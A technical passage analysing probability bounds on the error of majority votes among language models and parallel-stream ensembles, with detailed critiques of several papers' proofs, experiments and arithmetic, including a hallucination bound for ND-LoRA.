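With the figures above, the limits are 3.2% and 44.8%. The upper limit is tighter than Markov's bound even when the tandem loss is more than half the mean error rate, where the other second-order bounds are looser than Markov's. For the nine judges on MNLI, the upper limit is 56% instead of 65%, which is still twice the actual error.

A small test vote would not reveal the difference either. With error rates of 49% and 51% in the middle group, a vote of nine is wrong on about 23% and 25% of all questions. These figures approach 3% and 45% only with thousands of votes per question.

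The accuracy of a large vote depends on how many questions have a probability of a right answer above or below one half, and how close to one half those probabilities are. *Two Sample Sizes in Test-Time LLM Ensembling* (2026) builds its theory of weighted votes around this, using the margin, which is the probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely wrong one. On questions with a margin above a chosen threshold, the chance of a wrong vote shrinks quickly as votes are added. The proof assumes the vote gets all other questions wrong, so their share limits how good the guarantee can be.

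The variance that remains in a large ensemble need not cause a wrong majority. Yang and colleagues, in their paper on auditing reasoning trees, prove that the variance of the vote share does not vanish when the correlation stays positive, and conclude that adding agents does not guarantee increasingly reliable decisions. That conclusion is right, but a positive correlation does not rule out a perfect vote. For example, if a model has an error rate of 4% on each question in one half of a set and 44% on each question in the other half, the error correlation is 0.22, and a large enough vote still gets every question right.

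### Extra assumptions: competence and polarization

Assumptions about the shape of the distribution can give tighter bounds. In *When are ensembles really effective?*, Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023) call an ensemble competent if narrow wins are at least as common as equally narrow losses. That is, for every *t* from 0 to 1/2, *Z* must fall between *t* and 1/2 at least as often as between 1/2 and 1 − *t*. They prove that a competent ensemble's vote is wrong no more often than its average member, which halves Markov's bound. With two possible answers, the second-order Markov bound also halves, from four times the tandem loss to twice the tandem loss.

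A majority vote's error rate cannot be lower than the members' mean error rate minus their disagreement rate. If members are wrong 10% of the time on average and disagree on only 2% of questions, their majority vote is wrong at least 8% of the time. A builder who finds low disagreement can therefore rule out a large gain before paying for a larger ensemble.

Theisen and colleagues found that competence held in all their tests, which covered image and text classifiers and random forests. But the 80/20 example with many votes fails the condition, because 20% of the questions have an error rate of 80% and none have an error rate between 20% and 50% to balance them. Its vote is still better than its average member, so competence is sufficient but not necessary for voting to help. Any beta distribution with a mean below one half is competent. Since the beta model fitted the nine judges well, the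 condition is plausible for them, and it would lower the bound on their vote error from 65% to 32.5%, compared with an observed error of 28%.

Kim, Hodgkinson and colleagues, in *How many classifiers do we need?* (2024), measure the missing information with a single number, the polarization η:

η = P(*Z* > 1/2)/E[*Z*²]

The second-order Markov bound would be exact if its factor of 4 were replaced by the ratio of the probability of a wrong majority to the mean squared fraction of wrong votes. This ratio lies between 0 and 4, and for competent ensembles it is at most 2. In the 80/20 example with many votes, it is 0.20/0.136, or about 1.5. In the two extreme cases with the same variance, it is 0.24 and 3.3.

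Kim, Hodgkinson and colleagues conjecture that the polarization is below 4/3 for neural networks trained independently until they make no mistakes on their training data. In their comparison across image data sets, all but one of these networks fitted the conjecture. They also prove that, with high probability, the polarization is at most the larger of 4/3 and a figure computed from a labelled sample. As the sample grows, this figure approaches the polarization observed in the sample, so the theorem does not establish 4/3 as an upper bound in general.

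With the polarization in hand, they bound the vote error of *N* members by

(2η*N*/(*N* + 1)) × (mean error rate − half the disagreement rate)

For image classifiers, this bound was tighter than the earlier ones. It is somewhat circular, because with two possible answers and an odd number of members, P(*Z* > 1/2) is the vote error itself. Anyone with enough labelled questions to estimate the polarization can measure the vote error from the same data. The polarization becomes useful if it stays nearly constant as members change, as it did for the image classifiers. This allowed Kim, Hodgkinson and colleagues to predict the error of a much larger ensemble from three networks.

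It is unclear whether this carries over to language models. The nine judges on MNLI had a polarization of at least about 1.36, slightly above 4/3. But they are not networks of the kind the conjecture covers, and one panel is little evidence either way.

### Uses with language models

Theisen and colleagues studied a similar setting in 2023. Their classifiers included ensembles of 25 fine-tuned copies of BERT, an early language model, but these copies chose labels from a fixed list instead of generating text.

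*Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) applies the Cantelli bound to a vote among several roles played by a language model, assuming that all roles have the same accuracy and every pair has the same correlation. The bound falls as the correlation falls, from which the paper infers that more diverse roles improve the vote. This does not follow, because the vote error can rise even when its upper bound falls. Identical members with an error rate of 24% have a correlation of 1 and a vote error of 24%. In the extreme case above, the mean error rate is also 24% and the correlation is only 0.43, but the vote error is 44.8%.

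*RoPoLL* (2026) gives a variant for panels that assign numerical scores. If the judges are independent, the probability that too many of them are far from the truth is at most exp(−*N*β²/2), where *N* is the number of judges and β is the allowed excess in the share of bad judges. If the judges are correlated, the limit becomes 1/(β²*k*), where *k* is the effective number of judges. This limit is uninformative for the paper's experiments, where *k* is about 1.5 to 2 and β is 0.1 to 0.2, although the paper considers it sufficient. Even the most favourable of these values give 1/(0.04 × 2) = 12.5, and no probability exceeds 1. With β at 0.2, the limit falls below 1 only with more than 25 effective judges.

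Lamb and colleagues obtain informative PAC-Bayesian guarantees for language models, but for single judges rather than votes. They fine-tune a safety classifier by learning a very small set of adjustments. Compressing these into fewer bits reduces the penalty in the bound. In one configuration of an 8-billion-parameter model, sharing one scaling factor across layers reduced the number of bits needed from 576 to 80. The method needs no separate validation set, which helps when labelled safety data are scarce.

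Choosing weights with these bounds may also help less for neural networks than it did for simpler classifiers. *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) describes earlier work in which weighting neural networks with a tandem-loss bound gave no improvement over equal weights for the larger networks. It also notes that the formal guarantee no longer holds when the same procedure optimises both the networks and their weights. In 2025, Chakrabarti and Balachundhar used the Cantelli inequality differently, to bound hallucination inside a single model.

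### Why the bounds cannot certify rare failure

Suppose that each member of a very large ensemble has an error rate of 5%, and that the error correlation is only 0.01, far below any value reported above for language model judges. The variance of *Z* cannot fall below 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.000475, and the distance from the mean to one half is 0.45. The Cantelli bound is then

0.000475/(0.000475 + 0.2025) = 0.23%

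Adding members never lowers it further. The second-order Markov bound is 1.2%, and Markov's bound is 10%. A failure rate of 0.23% is 2,300 wrong votes per million questions, which may be acceptable for sorting support requests but not for approving payments automatically.

No formula can derive a lower bound from the mean and variance alone. If the error rate is just above one half on 0.23% of the questions and 4.9% on the rest, a very large vote fails on that 0.23%. An error rate of 2.8% on half of the questions and 7.2% on the other half has the same mean and variance, but a large vote then practically never fails.

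Certifying a failure rate of one in a million with the Cantelli bound would require about 235,000 effective votes from an ensemble of such members, so the error correlation could be at most about 0.000004. A test of ordinary size could not confirm a correlation that small, because with 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the measured correlation between two independent members by about 0.03.

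The finite-sample versions also limit how small the bound can be. Even if no member made a mistake on 1,000 questions, Masegosa and colleagues' formula would give a bound of 5.7% at 95% confidence, or 2.8% in the slightly tighter form they use for their final figures. Counting the ensemble's wrong votes directly gives a bound of 0.3% when there are none in 1,000.

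## A tail bound for hallucination in models with parallel streams

The Cantelli inequality works for any quantity with a known mean and variance, not only for votes. Chakrabarti and Balachundhar apply it to the numerical error inside a single model with parallel streams. Their paper, revised in 2026, gives an upper bound on the probability of hallucination that falls as the streams become less alike, and proposes a way to train them to be less alike. The proof contains a mistake, but a small correction gives a slightly weaker bound. The experiments measured something only loosely connected to the quantity in that bound.

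### How parallel streams lower the average loss

The design builds on ParScale, the parallel-stream method of Chen and colleagues. Each stream has its own learned prefix in every attention layer (which relates tokens to one another), so the streams process the same text slightly differently. Early in training, the network that weights the streams can give nearly all the weight to a few of them, so the others stop learning. Chen and colleagues prevent this by giving each of *P* streams a weight of at least 0.1/*P*.

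Their theory predicts the average loss of a model with *P* equally weighted streams:

loss = *E* + (*A*/*N*)ᵅ × ((1 − ρ)/*P* + ρ)

*N* is the number of parameters, *E* is the loss that no model can avoid, and *A* and α are constants. ρ is the correlation between the streams' relative errors in the probability of the next token. The last factor is the same as in the variance of an average, so the avoidable part of the loss is inversely proportional to the effective number of streams.

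Chen and colleagues could not predict ρ, so they trained models with up to 4.4 billion parameters and eight streams on 42 billion tokens and fitted a curve to the results. They found that *P* streams lower the loss about as much as multiplying the parameters by 1 + *k* ln *P*, with *k* at 0.39 for Python code and 0.33 for general text. On code, eight streams therefore have about the same effect as multiplying the parameters by 1.81. If the fitted curve is set equal to the theoretical one, the effective number of streams is 1.81ᵅ. Since α is well below 1 for language models, eight streams are equivalent to fewer than 1.81 independent ones, and ρ must be above 0.49.

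However, for a model with 1.6 billion parameters serving one query at a time, going to eight streams added 22 times less memory and 6 times less latency than reaching the same loss with more parameters.

### From noisy streams to a bound

Chakrabarti and Balachundhar focus on large errors rather than the average loss. Their theory starts from an ideal internal representation, a list of numbers from which the model would produce the ideal output. Each stream produces this representation plus noise that averages to zero. The model averages the streams' representations and decodes the result. The error is the distance between its output and the ideal one, and an output counts as a hallucination if the error is at least δ, whether or not the model has made something up.

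The paper measures the similarity of the streams with a diversity index, *D*. The software rescales each feature of the representation to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then computes the cosine similarity between each pair of streams at each token. This similarity is 1 if the two representations point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. *D* is the root mean square of these values over all tokens and pairs. Despite its name, the index is 0 for the most diverse streams and 1 for identical ones.

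Lemma 1 connects *D* to the mean correlation ρ between the streams' noise:

|ρ| ≤ *CD*, with *C* = κ²√*C*₄

Here a matrix turns representations into outputs, and κ is the ratio between the most and the least that it stretches any direction. *C*₄ limits how heavy the tails of the noise can be. Both constants are at least 1.

Theorem 1 puts *CD* in place of the correlation in the variance of an average, and the result into the Cantelli inequality:

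probability of hallucination ≤ *v*/(*v* + δ²), with *v* = σ²((1 − *CD*)/*P* + *CD*)

where σ² is the mean variance of the streams' noise. Suppose σ² is 1, δ is 2 and *C* is 1. For a single stream, *v* is 1 and the bound is 1/5, or 20%. Four streams with a *D* of 0.41 have a *v* of 0.56 and a bound of 12%. If *D* is 0.15, the bound is 8%, and if *D* is 1, it is 20% again.

Theorem 2 concerns the number of streams. It assumes that the correlation grows as streams are added, following ρ₀ + β(*P* − 1)ᵞ with positive β and γ. The bound then has a single minimum. With ρ₀ at 0.1, β at 0.05, γ at 1 and the same σ² and δ as before, and with the correlation itself in place of *CD*, the values are:

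| Streams | Correlation | Variance of the average | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 12.6% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 9.9% |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 11.5% |

The algebra of Theorem 2 is correct, but the bound's eventual rise comes entirely from the assumption that correlation grows. If the correlation stayed constant, the bound would fall with every added stream. Since it is only an upper bound, its rise doesn't mean that hallucinations become more frequent.

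### The mistake in the proof and what survives

The error is a distance, so it can never be negative. Its mean can therefore be zero only if the error is always zero, which would mean the model never makes a mistake. The proof nevertheless applies the Cantelli inequality as though the mean error were zero.

A simple case shows that the bound in Theorem 1 can be wrong. Suppose a model with one stream outputs a single number, and its noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The noise has mean 0 and variance 1, but the output is always a distance of 1 from the right answer. If δ is 1, every output counts as a hallucination, but the theorem gives a bound of 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. The Cantelli inequality would be appropriate if only errors in one direction mattered, such as outputs that are too high.

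The repair uses Markov's inequality and takes three steps. The theory assumes that decoding enlarges any difference between two representations by at most a factor of *L*, known as the Lipschitz constant, so the error is at most *L* times the length of the averaged noise. The mean squared length of the averaged noise is σ²((1 − ρ)/*P* + ρ). Finally, the error is at least δ exactly when its square is at least δ², and by Markov's inequality the probability of this is at most the mean squared error divided by δ². Together, these give:

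probability of hallucination ≤ *L*²σ²((1 − ρ)/*P* + ρ)/δ²

With *L* = 1 and ρ = *D*, the repair raises the bounds in the first example from 20%, 12% and 8% to 25%, 14% and 9%. In the case with noise of +1 or −1, the repaired bound is 100%, which equals the true probability. Theorem 2 still holds, because the repaired bound increases with the same variance.

Theorem 1 leaves out *L*, which can change the bound more than the choice of inequality does. If decoding can double a difference (*L* = 2), the repaired bounds are four times as high, at 100%, 56% and 36%. The variance formula also requires the streams' noise to have equal variance. If the variances differ, the noisier streams may be more correlated than the average pair, and the true variance is then higher than the formula gives.

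Assuming that the noise averages to zero excludes the kind of error that combining streams cannot fix. If all the streams also share a constant error of length *b*, the bound increases by *L*²*b*²/δ², however many streams there are. With *b* = *L* = 1 and δ = 2, the increase is 25 percentage points.

### Why *D* is a poor guide to shared errors

The repaired bound depends on the correlation between the streams' errors, but *D* compares their whole representations. Two streams that are always right have identical representations, so their *D* is 1 even though they make no errors.

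The difference can be calculated from the paper's own model of signal plus noise. Suppose the streams' noise is independent and has a tenth of the variance of the ideal representation. With many features, the cosine similarity is close to the share of the total variance that the streams have in common, so *D* is about 1/1.1, or 0.91, even though the error correlation is 0. For *D* to be 0.41, the variance of the independent noise has to be 1.44 times that of the ideal representation. Averaging four such streams leaves about 14 times as much noise variance as averaging four with a *D* of 0.91. Theorem 1 doesn't account for this because it treats σ² as fixed while *D* changes.

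In the same model, the index *D* cannot be lower than the error correlation, so a low *D* rules out a high correlation, but a high *D* can occur with either a low or a high correlation.

Lemma 1 depends on an even stronger assumption, which the paper calls feature alignment. Along each direction that the output matrix treats separately, the two streams' values must never have opposite signs. Some such assumption is necessary because representations that look unrelated can lead to very similar outputs. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but if the output matrix stretches the first number by 3, they become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0.8.

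The measured values of *D* are hard to reconcile with this assumption. If the signs always match and the values are otherwise independent and normally distributed, the cosine similarity is about 2/π, or 0.64. Chakrabarti and Balachundhar report values of 0.41 and 0.15 for their trained streams. Under the assumption, such low values are possible only if the two streams mostly use different directions, with each close to zero where the other is not.

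Even if the lemma holds, a large constant *C* can make it useless, because a correlation can't exceed 1 anyway. With *D* at 0.41, the lemma's bound is below 1 only if *C* is below about 2.4. That requires κ to be below about 1.6, which would be unusually low for a language model's output matrix.

### Separate adapters and a penalty

The training method, ND-LoRA, gives each stream its own LoRA adapters as well as its own prefix. A LoRA adapter adds the product of two small matrices to a large, frozen weight matrix, so training changes only a few numbers. ND-LoRA places the adapters on the parts of the attention layers that compute queries, keys and values.

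Chakrabarti and Balachundhar argue that prefixes are enough to lower the average loss but that reducing large errors requires separate adapters. They cite Chen and colleagues as finding prefixes better than LoRA for average loss, but the difference was tiny. Two streams lowered a small model's loss by 2.10% with prefixes and by 2.06% with LoRA, and combining the two methods lowered it by up to 2.24%.

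Training also includes a penalty taken from *Barlow Twins* (2021), a method for learning representations without labels. The correlations between every feature of one stream and every feature of another form a matrix, and the penalty grows as this matrix departs from one with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the original method, the two representations come from distorted versions of the same input. The ones make each feature agree across the two versions, and the zeros stop different features from carrying the same information.

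This is an odd way to make streams differ, because the penalty is zero only if every feature has a correlation of 1 with its counterpart in the other stream. The rescaled representations are then identical, and *D* is 1. Chakrabarti and Balachundhar see the positive diagonal as an advantage because it supports the feature alignment assumption.

In practice the penalty did lower *D*, probably because of the size of the table. With 896 features, it has 896 entries on the diagonal and 801,920 elsewhere. Two unrelated streams get a penalty of about 30, because only the diagonal entries are wrong, whereas two identical streams whose features typically have a correlation of 0.1 with one another get about 90. Separating the streams is therefore an easy way to reduce the penalty, although training could reduce it further by keeping the streams identical and making the features within each stream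 uncorrelated.

### What the tests found

All the experiments used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model by current standards, with about half a billion parameters. Its weights stayed frozen while the adapters and other added parts trained on 20 million tokens of general text. The stated settings are not quite consistent, since batches of 64 sequences of 1,024 tokens would use 20 million tokens in about 300 steps, not the 5,000 reported. The one-stream baseline had a larger adapter so that both versions had the same number of trainable parameters.

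Six of the 12 tests concern hallucination. Three come from HaluEval, in which the model judges whether a response, an answer or a summary contains a hallucination. MemoTrap checks whether it can follow an instruction that conflicts with a memorised phrase, and TruthfulQA, scored in two ways, covers common misconceptions. With four streams, the scores on 11 of the tests were:

| Test | One stream | ParScale | ND-LoRA |
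|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, dialogue | 46.4% | 45.9% | 51.6% |
| HaluEval, questions | 34.1% | 32.2% | 45.1% |
| HaluEval, summaries | 39.4% | 40.9% | 50.2% |
| MemoTrap | 62.9% | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| TruthfulQA, single answer | 24.5% | 25.3% | 26.2% |
| TruthfulQA, all true answers | 39.9% | 41.3% | 41.6% |
| Natural Questions | 6.5% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| NQ-swap | 55.4% | 54.2% | 53.5% |
| TriviaQA | 19.1% | 18.5% | 17.2% |
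| PopQA | 11.0% | 11.0% | 10.6% |
| Winogrande | 56.4% | 57.3% | 57.7% |

The reported improvement on the hallucination tests averages 14.6%, with a maximum of 25.6%. The largest gain was on HaluEval's summaries, where the score rose from 40.0% for one baseline to 50.2%. The 25.6% is a relative gain in the share of right answers. The share of wrong answers fell from 60.0% to 49.8%, a relative drop of 17%, so it would be wrong to describe the result as "25.6% fewer hallucinations".

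HaluEval's questions have yes-or-no answers. If about half the responses contain hallucinations, random guessing scores about 50%. The baseline scores below that on all three tests, and the best ND-LoRA score is 51.6%. A model can score well below 50% by replying with something other than yes or no, or by usually reversing the two. Some of the improvement may therefore come from answering in the expected form more often. Scores this close to chance are also not good evidence that a model can detect hallucinations.

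With four streams, ND-LoRA and ParScale differed little outside HaluEval. ND-LoRA led by 0.1 points on MemoTrap and by 0.9 and 0.3 points on TruthfulQA. With eight streams, it had a clear lead on MemoTrap, 68.9% to 63.9%, which is probably the method's best single result.

The comparison may also be unfair to ParScale. When Chen and colleagues added streams to a model they had already trained, its loss rose at first, and it needed about 200 million tokens to adapt. They trained it on 20 billion tokens in total, whereas Chakrabarti and Balachundhar used 20 million and also kept the original weights frozen.

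### The best number of streams for each test

The 14.6% average uses the best number of streams for each hallucination test, chosen using the same scores that are averaged. With four streams on every test, the reported average is 12.8%. Choosing the number of streams after seeing the scores has a larger effect on the knowledge tests. In a summary table comparing ND-LoRA with three other methods, its change in knowledge scores is only +0.2%. But the best number of streams was one for Natural Questions, PopQA, TriviaQA and the language-modelling test, so on those tests the table compares the baseline with itself.

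With four streams, the TriviaQA score fell from 19.1% to 17.2%, a relative loss of 10%, and the Natural Questions score fell by 9%. Language modelling also worsened, from 0.778 to 0.795 bits per byte. A stronger penalty noticeably improved results on two of the hallucination tests but made language modelling worse still. Chakrabarti and Balachundhar write that knowledge should not be expected to improve, since diversity adds no new facts, but this does not explain why the scores fell.

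They offer several replies to the concern about choosing the number of streams. Even the worst choice among two, four and eight beat the baseline on all six hallucination tests, by 6.4% on average. Always using four streams gave 97% of the best choice's performance, compared with about 88% for the one-stream baseline. They also built a simple router that chooses the number of streams based on the prompt's length and its ratio of questions to statements. It picks four streams for a 100-word prompt with no questions, and two if such a prompt has as many questions as statements. They report that the router reached 97% of the best performance across all 12 tests. This is the most useful reply, because it would let one system use fewer streams for factual questions. But they fitted the router on ten examples from each of the same tests, so it may do less well on other kinds of prompt.

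The comparison with the other methods has the same problem. Context-aware decoding, which favours words that the supplied text makes more likely, improved scores on the hallucination tests by 4.1%. On HaluEval's summaries it scored 49.4%, while ND-LoRA scored 48.1% with two streams and 50.2% with four.

The paper estimates that the model's latency is about 1.1 times that of a single stream, provided that the software computes all the adapters together. If the software runs the streams one after another, four streams take nearly four times as long as one.

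### Whether diversity caused the gains

A series of variants with four streams separates the parts of the method:

| Variant | *D* | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| ParScale | 0.999 | 0.5% |
| ParScale with the penalty | 0.999 | 1.4% |
| Separate adapters on all layers | 0.354 | 2.9% |
| The same with the penalty | 0.153 | 4.9% |
| Adapters on queries, keys and values only, with the penalty | 0.411 | 12.8% |

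The first four rows fit the theory, because the gain never falls as *D* falls. The last row doesn't fit, because it has by far the largest gain but a *D* more than twice that of the row above. Chakrabarti and Balachundhar conclude that placing the adapters where the model's representations form a bottleneck matters more than making the streams as different as possible. That is plausible, but it would mean that something other than lower *D* explains most of the gain. The table has no single-stream variant with adapters in the same places, which could show how much of the gain depends on having several streams.

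In another experiment in the paper, placement had a smaller effect. Restricting the adapters to the attention layers, in this case including their output matrices, improved scores on the six hallucination tests by an average of about 2.6%. Nearly all of that gain came from HaluEval's questions, while the score on HaluEval's summaries got 5.3% worse.

The paper also reports that, across configurations, scores on HaluEval's summaries are about 3.8 points lower for each increase of 0.001 in *D*, and that *D* accounts for 24% of the variation in scores. This slope cannot hold over a wide range of *D*. The last two variants in the table differ by 0.258 in *D*, which would imply a drop of more than 900 points on a 100-point scale.

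To test for causation, Chakrabarti and Balachundhar overwrote parts of one stream's representation with those of another, at random positions, in a trained model with four streams. This raised *D* by 0.024 to 0.031 and lowered the scores on three tests by 0.3 to 0.7 points. They suggest that the effects are small because the swaps produce representations unlike any the model saw in training. But this also makes the cause harder to identify, since almost any damage to the representations could lower the scores a little. A useful control would damage them to the same extent without changing *D*.

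The reported significance is also puzzling. Each result is based on 512 examples, so a drop of 0.5 points on HaluEval's summaries means two or three more wrong answers. In a paired comparison of right and wrong answers, a net change that small is at most about 1.7 standard errors, yet the paper gives a probability of about 1 in 60,000 of seeing such a result by chance. It mentions reusing the same resampling in both conditions, so the test may have counted repeated draws of the same examples as new data.

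According to the abstract, the theory explains 94.3% of the variation in reliability between different numbers of streams. Chakrabarti and Balachundhar got this figure by fitting two constants to curves that they had aligned at each test's own best number of streams. Aligning curves this way would produce a peak even if every score were pure chance, because each curve would still have a highest point and the average of the aligned curves would peak there. They also tested only four numbers of streams, so a good fit to a curve with one peak is weak support for Theorem 2.

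No other group seems to have published a replication. The results don't establish that lower *D* reduces hallucination, but they justify trying separate adapters on a larger model, preferably with a fixed number of streams and tests on which the baseline clearly beats chance.

### Other work on training for diversity

Training members to disagree can make them less accurate. In Krogh and Vedelsby's relation, more disagreement reduces the ensemble's error only if the members' average error rises by less. When every member answers a question correctly, training can create disagreement only by making some member wrong. This happens more often when the members are better.

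This fits *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe et al., 2024), which found that encouraging diversity during training helped ensembles of small networks but harmed ensembles of large ones. The paper recommends building ensembles from more powerful members even if they are less diverse. A half-billion-parameter language model with frozen weights differs from both kinds of network, so the finding does not show that ND-LoRA would fail on larger models, but it is a reason for doubt.

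Streams can also exchange information before the final merge. In *BatchParScale*, Raaschou-Jensen, Kaya and Elliott (2026) let a few positions in each stream read from the corresponding positions in the others, which gave a lower language-modelling loss than ParScale in small-scale training. They also tested whether specific facts crossed between streams by placing a fact in one stream and asking about it in another. Small models trained for this task often succeeded, but ordinary language models stayed close to chance on most such tests, even when they could answer perfectly with the fact and the question in the same stream. A lower average loss therefore did not guarantee that one stream could supply what another lacked. Communication might also make the streams' errors more alike, since mistakes can spread between streams too.

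### A later bound for answers from several models

A bound from 2026 uses the number of wrong answers, so it avoids the problem of comparing representations. *Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk* (Fang, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that samples several answers from each of several models and selects the one most similar to the rest. The system gives no answer if the agreement is below a threshold.

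They assume the worst case, in which all wrong answers agree, so the system fails when the share of wrong answers reaches the threshold. Each model's error rate follows a beta distribution across questions, as in the voting model that fitted the nine judges. In their example, four models give four answers each, the mean error rate is 10% and the threshold is 70%. If all 16 answers were independent, the probability of failure would be about 1 in 100 million. With a correlation of 0.5 between answers from the same model, it would be about 1 in 10,000.

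The calculation still assumes that different models err independently, but measurements show that their errors are correlated. If all 16 answers had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the same beta model would give a failure probability of 4.3%, several hundred times as high. Fang and colleagues propose to estimate each model's error rate during use from how far its answers are from the consensus. That method cannot detect the correlation between models' errors, because when all the models make the same mistake, each of them appears to be right.

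## Exponential bounds for repeated votes, on one question and over a million steps

The Cantelli bound uses only the mean and variance of the wrong votes, so it does not exploit full independence. Separate samples from one model are independent for a fixed question, so the probability that their vote misses the modal answer shrinks exponentially with the number of samples.

### Two possible answers

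Suppose a model has an error rate of *p*, below 1/2, on one yes-or-no question, and *m* independent samples vote on it. On average, *mp* of the votes are wrong. If ties count as failures, the vote fails when at least *m*/2 of the votes are wrong, which is *m*(1/2 − *p*) more than the average.

The Cantelli bound comes from squaring an excess like this. Hoeffding's bound, named after the statistician Wassily Hoeffding, comes from putting it in an exponent. Let *X* be the excess and *t* any positive number. The vote fails exactly when exp(*tX*) is at least exp(*tm*(1/2 − *p*)). By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most the mean of exp(*tX*) divided by exp(*tm*(1/2 − *p*)). Because the votes are independent, the mean of exp(*tX*) is a product of *m* equal factors, one per vote, and Hoeffding proved that each factor is at most exp(*t*²/8). Together these give a bound of

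exp(*mt*²/8 − *tm*(1/2 − *p*))

It is smallest when *t* is 4(1/2 − *p*), which gives:

P(wrong majority) ≤ exp(−2*m*(1/2 − *p*)²)

With an error rate of 30%, the two bounds compare as follows:

| Independent votes | Exact vote error | Hoeffding | Cantelli |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9.9% | 49% | 37% |
| 31 | 1.0% | 8% | 14% |
| 101 | 0.001% | 0.03% | 5% |

The Cantelli bound is tighter for nine votes, but with many votes it falls only in inverse proportion to their number, while each extra vote multiplies Hoeffding's bound by the same factor, here 0.92. However, Hoeffding's bound requires the votes to be mutually independent, and the Cantelli bound requires only that no two be correlated.

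### Winning with less than half of the votes

With more than two possible answers, the right one needs only more votes than any other. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. A single sample is wrong 60% of the time, so the bound above does not apply, but a vote over many samples nearly always returns the right answer because the wrong votes are split three ways.

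A similar argument gives a bound for this case. Let *p*₁ be the share of the most common answer and *p*₂ the share of a rival. Score each vote −1 for the leader, +1 for the rival and 0 for anything else, and let *S* be the total. The rival ties or wins when *S* is at least 0, and the probability of this is at most the mean of exp(*tS*), which is

(*p*₁exp(−*t*) + *p*₂exp(*t*) + 1 − *p*₁ − *p*₂)^*m*

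This is smallest when exp(*t*) is √(*p*₁/*p*₂), which gives:

P(rival ties or wins) ≤ (1 − (√*p*₁ − √*p*₂)²)^*m* ≤ exp(−*m*(√*p*₁ − √*p*₂)²)

*Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) gives the tighter form on the left, and *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives the simpler one on the right. If there are several rivals, adding up their terms bounds the probability that the vote fails. In the example, 200 votes give about 0.1% per rival, or 0.3% in total.

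The runner-up's term dominates this sum when there are many votes. With few votes and many possible answers, rare answers can make the sum useless. If the leader has a 40% share and there are nine votes, each rival adds at least 2.7 percentage points to the bound, however rare it is, so 40 rivals push the bound above 100%.

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan show that the form on the left has the best possible exponent for large numbers of votes. They also give a normal approximation, which is easier to interpret but can be too optimistic. With 101 votes and a 30% error rate, the approximation gives an error of 0.0006%, less than half the exact 0.0013%, and the gap widens as votes are added.

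### What the vote certifies

These bounds limit the probability that the vote misses the modal answer, whether or not that answer is correct. If a wrong answer's share *p*ₖ is larger than the right answer's share *p*₁, Nguyen and colleagues prove that the right answer wins a vote of *m* samples with a probability of at most exp(−*m*(√*p*ₖ − √*p*₁)²). For example, if the wrong answer has a share of 70% and the right answer 30%, a single sample is right 30% of the time, but a vote of 101 samples is right at most 0.02% of the time.

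Nguyen and colleagues also analyse votes in which a reward model (a separate model that grades responses) scores each response and the answer with the highest total score wins. In a large vote, the answer with the highest product of share and mean score wins, so a less common answer can beat a more common one. For example, an answer with a 30% share and a mean score of 0.9 beats one with a 50% share and a mean score of 0.5, because 0.27 is more than 0.25. Scoring corrects the vote only if the reward model tends to score right answers higher.

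### Two mistakes in a published guarantee

Liu and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models with Self-Consistency-Based Hallucination Detection*, use Hoeffding's bound to calculate how many samples a vote needs. For an error rate *p* and a target δ, they correctly derive a minimum of 2 ln(1/δ)/(1 − 2*p*)² samples. For an error rate of 30% and a target of 1%, they get 11.5 and conclude that 12 samples are enough, but the formula gives 9.21/0.16 = 57.6, so the vote needs 58. They seem to have doubled 0.4 instead of squaring it, since 9.21/0.8 is 11.5.

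The exact error of 12 votes is 11.8% if ties count as errors, or 7.8% if a coin flip settles them. The bound is conservative, and 31 votes are enough to bring the error below 1%, but 12 are far too few. Liu and Fang also write that 5 to 10 samples bring the error below 1% for models with error rates of 20% to 30%. Even in the most favourable case, with 10 samples and an error rate of 20%, the vote is wrong 2% of the time if a coin flip settles ties.

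In another theorem, they confuse agreement with truth. They claim that the share of responses containing a given statement converges to the statement's "factuality", which they define as the probability that a response contains the statement and the statement is correct. But if a false statement appears in 40% of responses, the share converges to 40%, while its factuality is 0. They do mention this problem among their limitations, under the name "collective hallucination".

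### Stopping when the lead is large enough

The number of votes needed depends mostly on how close the two leading answers are. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan estimate it as 2(*p*₁ + *p*₂)/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)² × ln(1/ε), where ε is the accepted probability of certifying the wrong leader. With two possible answers and ε at 5%, this gives:

| Shares of the two answers | Approximate number of votes |
|---|---|
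| 90% and 10% | 9 |
| 70% and 30% | 37 |
| 55% and 45% | 600 |
| 51% and 49% | 15,000 |

The shares are unknown in advance, so any fixed number of votes is more than some questions need and too few for others. Nguyen and colleagues train a small network to choose a reasoning method and a number of samples from the question, before the model generates anything. They use their bounds to relate choices that differ only in the number of samples. On competition mathematics problems, this matched the accuracy of individual methods with up to 75% fewer tokens.

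Another solution is to choose the number of answers during sampling. *Best-of-Infinity* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) treats a vote of unlimited size as the ideal and approximates it by letting the agreement among the answers determine how many to draw. But each check is another chance to mistake a random lead for a real one. A builder who repeats an ordinary 5% significance test after every vote will eventually declare a leader, even between two equally common answers.

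A betting scheme avoids this. The software starts with a stake of 1 and bets on answer A against answer B. Each vote for A multiplies the stake by 1.5, each vote for B multiplies it by 0.5, and other votes leave it unchanged. If A is no more common than B, the stake does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The software can therefore check the stake after every vote and stop when it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that A is more common than B. Eight votes for A in a row are enough, and each vote for B requires about two more votes for A.

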